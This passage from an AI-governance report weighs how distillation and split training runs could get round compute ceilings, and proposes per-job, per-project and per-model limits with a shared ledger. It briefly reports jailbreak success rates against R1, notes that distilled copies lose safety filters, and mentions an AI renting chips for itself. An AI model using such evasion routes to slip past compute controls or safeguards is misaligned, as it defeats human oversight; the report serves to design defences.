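The row for Qwen 32B with its own reinforcement learning comes from a control experiment. Guo and colleagues gave the same base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with 512 attempts per step. If the attempts averaged 5,000 tokens, this training took about three times as much compute as the distillation. The resulting model did worse than the distilled one on every test.

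### A thousand examples

The s1 experiment went further by choosing its examples carefully. Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write its reasoning for each. They discarded badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could answer. They then picked 1,000 of the remaining questions, spread over 50 subjects, favouring those with longer reasoning.

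Training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial improvement over training on the selected 1,000. Sets of 1,000 picked at random, or for length or variety alone, gave much worse results on AIME. Only about 54% of the selected examples reached the right answer. The student seems to have learnt mainly how to reason at length, which it could also learn from wrong solutions.

The trained model scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 26.7% for the model it started from. The researchers then made it think for longer by preventing it from stopping and adding the word "Wait", which raised the score to 56.7%. The Gemini teacher scored 60.0%. The test has only 30 questions, so student and teacher were one question apart, and a different set of questions could have reversed their order.

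According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the fine-tuning would cost a few tens of dollars at typical cloud prices. That figure excludes the work of generating 59,000 answers and testing which ones to keep. Anyone repeating the experiment could skip most of that work, because the researchers published the 1,000 examples.

### Results since then

The scores above were impressive in early 2025 but are ordinary now. Qwen3-1.7B, which has fewer than two billion parameters, scores 48.3% on AIME 2024 before any further training. Researchers raised that to 58.3%, slightly above s1-32B, in four hours on eight A100s, or about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP at 40% utilisation. However, AIME 2024 questions have been online since early 2024, so newer models may have been trained on some of them.

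On-policy distillation has also become a standard part of post-training. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, all from Chinese developers, among the models trained with it. Early evidence of how much compute it saves came from Thinking Machines Lab. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that the method brought a model to 70% on AIME 2024 in 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. If the GPUs were H100s at 40% utilisation, distillation used 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP and reinforcement learning used 2.6 × 10^22. Only the reinforcement learning would have needed approval under the draft treaty.

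The amount of computation needed from the teacher is also falling. In *Spend Teacher Tokens Where They Matter*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) use the teacher only on questions the student sometimes but not always answers correctly. For those questions, they pick the failed attempts in which the student's internal calculations drift furthest from those in a successful attempt. Across three pairs of models and six mathematics tests, the teacher read only 3% to 5% as much text as usual, with comparable results.

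For a 400-billion-parameter teacher, that would cut scoring from 800 billion operations to about 40 billion for each token the student writes. A rule that counts the teacher's forward passes will therefore capture less and less compute, even if the student learns just as much.

### When distillation stops paying

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, is the most systematic study of the limits. The researchers trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students started from scratch and learnt from the teachers' probabilities. The researchers then fitted a formula for prediction error that matched their results to within about 1%.

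"Distillation Scaling Laws" found that distillation beats ordinary training only if a teacher already exists or has other uses that justify training it, and the student's compute stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, a model trained directly on the data does at least as well, because it can learn as much from the data as its size allows, while a student is usually limited by its teacher's errors.

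Whether distillation counts as cheap also depends on what goes into the bill. With the usual approximation for the cost of a forward pass, the full cost is

total = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and teacher, D_S is the number of tokens used for distillation, and D_T is the number used to train the teacher. The first term covers training the student, the second computing the teacher's probabilities, and the third training the teacher.

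Training an 8-billion-parameter student on 500 billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Computing a 70-billion-parameter teacher's probabilities for those tokens brings the total to 9.4 × 10^22. Including the developer's training of the teacher on 15 trillion tokens brings it to 6.4 × 10^24. Only the last figure exceeds a ceiling of 10^24.

When Busbridge and colleagues included the teacher's training in the total, the distilled student was always worse than a model trained directly with the same compute. Under a full ancestry count, an applicant who wanted the best model of a given size would therefore have no reason to distil it. This is good technical support for using such a count in pretraining. The result may not apply to teaching an existing model to reason, which their study didn't test. DeepSeek's control experiment doesn't show whether it does, because the model trained by reinforcement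 learning got far less compute than the teacher had.

A stronger teacher can also make the student worse. The Apple researchers found that improving the teacher helped at first, then made no difference, and eventually did harm because its predictions became too hard for the student to imitate. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of on-policy methods, says that training with these methods may likewise be unstable when the student is much weaker than its teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* also raises doubts about whether on-policy distillation will scale to long tasks, which matters because companies increasingly want models that can work alone for hours.

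### What the student brings

Distilling a strong reasoning model seems to take little compute partly because most of the compute went into pretraining the student beforehand. Qwen2.5-32B is usually reported to have been trained on 18 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than DeepSeek-V3 took, and over a thousand times as much as the distillation that followed.

The performance of the models distilled from R1 depends heavily on their base models. All of them trained on the same samples, yet their AIME scores range from 28.9% at 1.5 billion parameters to 72.6% at 32 billion. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on AIME, though the Llama model did better on GPQA. Qwen's advantage on AIME must come from something other than size, perhaps more mathematics in its pretraining.

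An applicant who trains a new model under a low ceiling and then distils a frontier model into it will get much less than one who distils into a strong open model. A facility could use this difference in its rules. The MIRI draft leaves existing models available, so in practice it allows the more effective option.

The gains also carry over unevenly to other subjects. R1's smallest student beat GPT-4o on AIME by almost 20 points but was 16 points behind it on both science and programming. Mathematics and programming made up about 92% of the tokens in its training data, and science outside mathematics only about 1%. The s1 model improved by 30 points on AIME and about 11 on GPQA. Some of its training clearly helped with science, but a small student with a high mathematics score can still be very weak in chemistry.

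None of the R1 students in the table beat R1 on any of the three tests, but some students in the Apple experiments did surpass their teachers, at least in prediction error. Guo and colleagues also expect that adding reinforcement learning after distillation could substantially improve their students.

The training that raised Qwen3-1.7B to 58.3% is more surprising because the teacher was weaker than the student. The researchers measured how reinforcement learning had changed the small teacher and used that change, rather than the teacher's answers, as the training signal for the student. If this works for larger models, someone could do the compute-heavy reinforcement learning on a small model and apply the result to a big one. A facility that checked only whether the teacher was stronger than the student would miss this.

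### Copying an ability and creating one

A ceiling may aim to stop existing abilities from spreading or to stop new ones from appearing. Distillation spreads existing abilities with so little compute that lowering the ceiling hardly helps to stop it. To exclude s1, the limit would have to be below 10^19 FLOP, and the facility would then have to turn away almost everyone who wanted to adapt a large language model.

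Distillation can also remove safeguards. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of questions that used tricks to get past its training. With a separate filter checking its inputs and outputs, the figure fell to 4.3%. A student model trained on another model's answers doesn't include that filter, so a company may restrict a dangerous ability in its own product and still lose control of it through the product's output.

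For new abilities, the evidence favours keeping a ceiling, though less clearly. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical but that going "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. If so, a ceiling of 10^24 on new models and 10^23 on post-training would still make it hard to reach a new ability first. But this is one company's experience, and results from training with a weaker teacher suggest that small runs may contribute more to new abilities than DeepSeek assumed.

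The two aims are also connected because frontier training produces the teachers that small runs distill from. If a worldwide agreement stopped frontier training, student models could approach the best existing models but would have few stronger ones to copy. If the cap applies to only one facility, other companies will keep producing stronger teachers, and the facility's users can stay close behind with very little compute.

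### Accusations of copying, and the law

Companies already treat distillation as a threat. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange held 5,000 tokens, training a model with 32 billion active parameters on all of them would take about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, well below the draft treaty's post-training limit. The exchange and account counts are Anthropic's own, and they don't measure how much the accused companies' models gained. Critics replied that American companies had trained on other people's work without asking.

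OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek a year earlier. DeepSeek answered in print that it had pretrained R1's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding synthetic data. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learnt from them indirectly. If that is right, a developer can distil a competitor's model to some extent without intending to, and even an honest applicant couldn't list every teacher model.

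Lawmakers have mostly ignored which teacher a model was distilled from. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 was an exception. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, as well as any model that a developer distilled from one of those using more than $5 million of compute. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million would buy 2.5 million H100-hours, or up to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student would have cost about $3,000 to train, well under a thousandth of the $5 million threshold, so the clause would not have covered it. The governor and legislature later agreed on changes that moved the act closer to California's SB 53, which doesn't mention teachers, so the clause may not be current law.

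Enforcement is weak in the European Union, the United States and Britain. Ansari points out that all three rely on developers to report their own compute, and that none can independently check whether someone has used distillation to get round a threshold.

### What a facility could do about it

Counting the teacher's compute would work in principle, but the result depends almost entirely on how much of it is included. Including only the compute the teacher uses to write the student's training text makes little difference, since DeepSeek's student would have stayed below 10^22 FLOP. Multiplying the student's compute by ten, as Pistillo and Villalobos suggest, would bring s1 to only 10^20 FLOP. Including all the compute used to train the teacher would block s1, but it would also block a chemistry group that had asked the same teacher to write a few hundred practice questions.

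A list of permitted teachers would be more precise. As with base models, the operators could set a cutoff date and review any teacher that is newer or closed. This rule is easiest to enforce for on-policy distillation, because the teacher has to run while the student trains. *Miles v0.1* describes a system in which the teacher runs either beside the student or on a separate server that returns its probabilities. The operators can inspect a teacher on their own chips and block connections to an outside server. The teacher in that system must also split text into the same tokens as the student, which rules out many pairs of models.

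Written answers are much harder to police, because a thousand examples fit in a small file with no record of who wrote them. The operators could require applicants to declare their sources and look for signs of a particular model's style, but someone who rewrote the answers would probably avoid detection.

The remaining option is to test the student, which works however the student learnt. Operators can't test the student before it is trained, but they can test the teacher and treat its scores as a rough guide to what the student might reach. Once the student is trained, they should test it on subjects outside its training data and give it as much time to think as a user could, since s1 gained almost seven points from longer thinking with no further training.

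Most facilities can't spare the effort to test every fine-tuned model. A reasonable compromise is to test every student whose declared teacher is not on the list, plus a random sample of the rest, and to compare each with its base model. If training that was meant to improve a model's Korean also makes it much better at virology, the operators should withhold its parameters until the applicant explains where the training data came from.

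## Limits per job, per project and per applicant

The ceilings discussed so far apply to a training run, but computing centres allocate time by project. An applicant proposes a project, receives a number of hours and submits jobs. One run may take dozens of jobs, and one project may contain hundreds of runs. The members of a capped facility therefore have to decide which operations to count together towards a ceiling.

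### Limits on a single job

Computing centres use a scheduler, a program that queues jobs and assigns them chips. It can stop any job that exceeds a set number of chips or hours. If operators capped jobs at 512 H100s for 14 days, the largest job would do about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP at 16 bits and 40% utilisation. A well-tuned 8-bit job could do about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in the same time, so operators would have to stop it after about 55 hours to keep it below 10^23 FLOP.

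Training can continue after a job ends, because the next job can load the last saved checkpoint. Twenty permitted jobs of 10^23 FLOP run this way add up to 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the draft treaty's limit for a new model, and produce essentially the same model as one long job.

A large training run can pass under a per-job limit without anyone cheating, because many centres end every job after a day or two to give other users a turn, so large runs normally take many jobs. A one-day job on 1,000 H100s does about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 30 such jobs, each below a job limit of 10^23 FLOP.

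A job limit is still useful because it forces pauses in which operators can test checkpoints. If no job may exceed 10^23 FLOP, a 10^24 FLOP run has to stop at least nine times.

### Whether the MIRI draft adds up successive runs

Scher and colleagues' draft would ban any training or post-training run above the relevant limit. Neither its training article nor its definitions include a rule for adding up successive runs on one model. The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, so an inspector could reasonably treat twenty jobs of interrupted pretraining as one run.

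That wording covers separate rounds of post-training less clearly. Suppose a developer trains an old model on ten subjects, one after another, using 9 × 10^22 FLOP for each. The total is 9 × 10^23 FLOP, nine times the post-training limit, yet each run complies. The developer wouldn't even have to report rounds that used less than 10^22 FLOP each.

The definition also covers large searches over training settings, so the draft seems to add up the compute used in a hundred parallel trials, even if the developer keeps only one of the resulting models. It does not seem to add up the compute used in ten successive rounds that all improve the same model. A rule meant to prevent dangerous models should do the reverse.

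The drafters were more careful about hardware. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections or work together over a network, and nobody may rotate unmonitored chips among sites to evade monitoring. Barnett warns that developers might also spread training over separate sites that each comply with the rules.

Officials would have some power over repeated training. They could refuse a single run or pause a whole class of runs over worrying abilities, and the research rules cover training methods designed to evade the thresholds. Attentive inspectors would probably notice the tenth round of training on one model. But they would then have to argue about whether ten runs count as one, which a numerical limit was supposed to prevent.

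### What public facilities award

Public computing centres already limit each project's compute by awarding it a fixed number of hours. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) allocates time on supercomputers in several countries, including through its AI Factories, which support companies and researchers working on AI. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers small companies up to 50,000 GPU hours over at most three months, and its *AI Factories Access Calls* describes larger awards lasting up to a year. IT4I's *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), a presentation by a Czech supercomputing centre, puts the maximum for the larger awards at 2.4 million GPU hours.

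The table converts the awards to FLOP at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. It assumes that each node, or server, has four chips and that the chips are as fast as the H100, except on Leonardo, an Italian machine with older A100s. The last column shows which of three limits (10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP) would let an applicant use the whole award for one training run.

| Type of access | Size of award | FLOP | Lowest limit that allows it |
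|---|---|---|---|
| Playground, for new users | 5,000 GPU hours | 7 × 10^21 | 10^22 |
| Fast Lane | 10,000 to 50,000 GPU hours | 1.4 to 7 × 10^22 | 10^23 |
| Large Scale | 50,000 to 2.4 million GPU hours | 7 × 10^22 to 3.4 × 10^24 | 10^23 for the smallest, none for the largest |
| AI for Science | 20,000 to 90,000 node hours | 1.1 to 5.1 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
| Regular, Leonardo | 25,000 to 220,000 node hours | 4.5 × 10^22 to 4 × 10^23 | 10^23 for the smallest, 10^24 for the largest |
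| Regular, MareNostrum 5 in Spain | 20,000 to 100,000 node hours | 1.1 to 5.7 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
| Regular, JUPITER | 25,000 to 220,000 node hours | 1.4 × 10^23 to 1.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 for the smallest, none for the largest |

The largest industrial award equals 86% of the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3. On A100s, the same number of hours would give only about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so a facility that awards hours has to convert them to FLOP separately for each chip type.

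The size of a limit also depends on whether it is counted in GPU hours or node hours. IT4I's *Get access* gives the AI for Science awards as 20,000 to 90,000 GPU hours, while the centre's presentation gives the same numbers in node hours. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) also lists its resources in node hours. With four chips per node, the smallest award is just above 10^23 FLOP if counted in node hours, but a quarter of that, well below 10^23, if counted in GPU hours.

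EuroHPC JU (2026) offered the winner of its Frontier AI Grand Challenge up to 2.5% of its total computing capacity for a year to do the kind of training a frontier cap would exclude. According to DIGITAL SME's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, applicants had to propose a general-purpose model with at least 400 billion parameters that could outperform the best existing systems.

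According to the presentation, EuroHPC's total speed is about 900 million billion operations a second, rising to about 2 billion billion in 2026. If those are 64-bit figures, and 16-bit arithmetic is 24 times faster as on Alps, the award amounts to between 7 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. None of the three limits would allow a run of that size. The award is also well below the 5 × 10^26 FLOP estimated for Grok 4, so the winner would need much better methods to match the frontier.

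Staff judge Playground and Fast Lane applications on technical feasibility alone, and decide within two working days for Playground and four for Fast Lane. For Large Scale awards they also consider innovation and impact. None of the published criteria cover what a finished model might be able to do. A facility that wanted to review every run above 10^22 FLOP would have to complete a safety check within the four days allowed for Fast Lane, or make small companies wait longer.

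### Limits on a project

A per-project limit takes little extra work to set up, because an award is already a project total. It also counts the twenty resumed jobs together, provided they all belong to one project.

The project limit is hard to set because the final training run is only part of the work. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggests that developing a model might take two to four times the compute of the final run. Under a project limit of 10^24 FLOP, a group that needed that much would have only 2.5 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP for its final run. If the operators raised the limit to 4 × 10^24 FLOP to allow for trials, a group that skipped them could use the full amount to train one model.

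Limits on a project's total compute also restrict research that needs many independent runs. Suppose a weather group wants to compare 150 designs, each trained with about 10^22 FLOP. The project would use about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total, although each model would use only about a hundredth of the draft treaty's limit. Running fewer comparisons would make the group's conclusions less reliable without making anyone safer.

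The boundaries of a project are partly administrative. Under a 2026 Finnish call for time on the LUMI supercomputer, a consortium could choose to run its award as one or more computing projects. Work on one model can also span successive projects. AI for Science awards last six months, so a group that won the maximum twice in a row could put about 10^24 FLOP into one model while each project used only half that.

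### Limits on an applicant

A limit on each applicant's total compute would catch a company that divides one training effort among several projects. Similarly, American banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their transactions across days and accounts. This practice, called structuring, later became a crime in itself. Egan and Heim expect some AI developers to do the same with compute, or to pose as several customers.

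The difficulty with a limit per applicant is deciding who counts as one. If forty independent groups at a university each use 5 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, the university's total is 2 × 10^24. If the university counts as one applicant and the limit is 10^24 per year, half the groups would have to wait until the next year, while a start-up with six employees would have the same allowance as the whole university. Counting by lead researcher would be fairer to universities, but two colleagues could then take turns applying to get around the limit.

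Limits are also hard to apply to joint projects. If five universities share a run and the operators count a fifth of its compute against each university's limit, the partners can together use five times the normal limit. If the operators count the full amount against all five, researchers lose allowance by working together.

An applicant's total compute works better as a trigger for review than as a ceiling. When an applicant's projects together exceed 10^24 FLOP, a reviewer could check whether they share code, data or saved parameters. The reviewer would quickly clear forty unrelated groups at a university, but not a company with four projects feeding one model.

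### A running total for each model

None of these units follows the model itself, which is what the ceiling is supposed to limit. The operators could attach a running total to each saved copy:

new total = total of the starting copy + operations in this job

The total starts at zero for a model trained from scratch and for an existing model from outside the facility, but the outside model would come under the lower limit for post-training. Unlike an ancestry count, this total leaves out the compute used to train the outside model and any teacher model, so the chemistry group could still fine-tune a strong open model. The developer who trained an old model on ten subjects would have to stop after one subject, because a second round would bring the total to 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

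Operators should count the total separately for each branch of a model. If one group trains a model to 5 × 10^23 FLOP and two others each add 2 × 10^23 to their own copy, each new model has a total of 7 × 10^23. A hundred groups could therefore adapt the same open model without using up one another's allowance. If someone merges the two new models, operators should count each computation once, for a total of 9 × 10^23.

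Compute used on failed work should count towards the project's total but not the model's. If a job crashes and the group restarts from the previous day's copy, the lost day of training used the facility's chips but did not contribute to the final parameters.

### A combined rule

A facility that adopted the draft treaty's thresholds could limit each job to 10^23 FLOP and each new model to a cumulative 10^24 FLOP. Further training of an outside model would be limited to a total of 10^23 FLOP. A project limit of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would leave room for trials. Applicants would have no fixed limit, but the facility would review them when the combined compute of their projects passed 10^24 FLOP. The table compares this rule with limits on only one of these units.

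| Case | Job limit of 10^23 | Project total of 10^24 | Applicant total of 10^24 | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One new model in twenty resumed jobs of 10^23 | allow all | stop after ten | stop after ten | stop after ten |
| 150 independent weather models at 10^22 each | allow all | stop after 100 | stop after 100 | allow all, with a review |
| One company's two projects, each putting 8 × 10^23 into the same new model | allow | allow | stop at 10^24 | stop at 10^24 |
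| The same, but with two unrelated companies | allow | allow | allow | stop at 10^24 |
| Forty university groups using 5 × 10^22 each | allow | allow | stop after twenty groups | allow, with a review |

In the fourth case, only the running total stops the second company, and it works only if the operators' records are good enough for them to recognise the parameters the company brings.

Reviews should start before a limit is reached. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of a threshold. For a new model, the warnings would come at 5 × 10^23 and 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which leaves reviewers time to test the saved copy and ask what the remaining training is for.

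Egan and Heim expected few customers to come close to the threshold, since most would use far less compute and frontier developers far more. That was plausible for the threshold they proposed, around the compute used to train GPT-4, but it is much less so at 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP, where many public awards and scientific models fall. A facility with lower limits should expect frequent warnings and hire enough reviewers to handle them.

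### Identity checks and a shared ledger

Egan and Heim's proposal adapts the know-your-customer rules that banks follow. Before a customer crossed the compute threshold, the cloud company would verify its registration, directors and owners, ask what the computing was for, and keep a record of the decision. Identifying the owners matters most for enforcing a limit per applicant, because two companies with different names may belong to the same person. Checking that the customer is a real legal entity would also make it harder for an AI system to rent chips for itself.

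These checks identify the customer, not the model, so a facility that keeps running totals needs a second set of records.

For each saved copy, the ledger would record a digital fingerprint of the parameters, the fingerprint of the copy it came from, the operations added, and the project and applicant responsible. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it doesn't reveal the parameters. However, changing a single parameter produces a different fingerprint, so the operators would also have to compare the parameters with those of earlier copies. Some companies would object to this because they guard their parameters closely. The comparison could run on the facility's machines, with only the result going to the operators.

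Training done elsewhere is the main gap. If an applicant brings a model whose parameters aren't in the ledger, the operators can't verify how much compute went into it. The operators could treat it as an outside model and apply the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. Honest developers would then have a reason to register early, since a registered new model could continue up to 10^24 FLOP.

Sharing the ledger between facilities would stop a group from training a model to 8 × 10^23 FLOP at one centre and then continuing at another with the count reset to zero. Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competing cloud companies. They suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

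Public facilities should find it easier to share usage records. EuroHPC JU already awards time on machines in several countries, so it could keep one ledger for all of them. Without a shared ledger, a company using two systems through Fast Lane, where each application can cover only one system, would appear in two centres' records, each showing only part of its work.

The rules also need penalties. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the bank reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston that year, though customers also became more evasive. A facility could withdraw an applicant's remaining hours for a false declaration about the starting model. It should penalize applicants less if they report their own mistakes, because otherwise they will have a reason to hide them.
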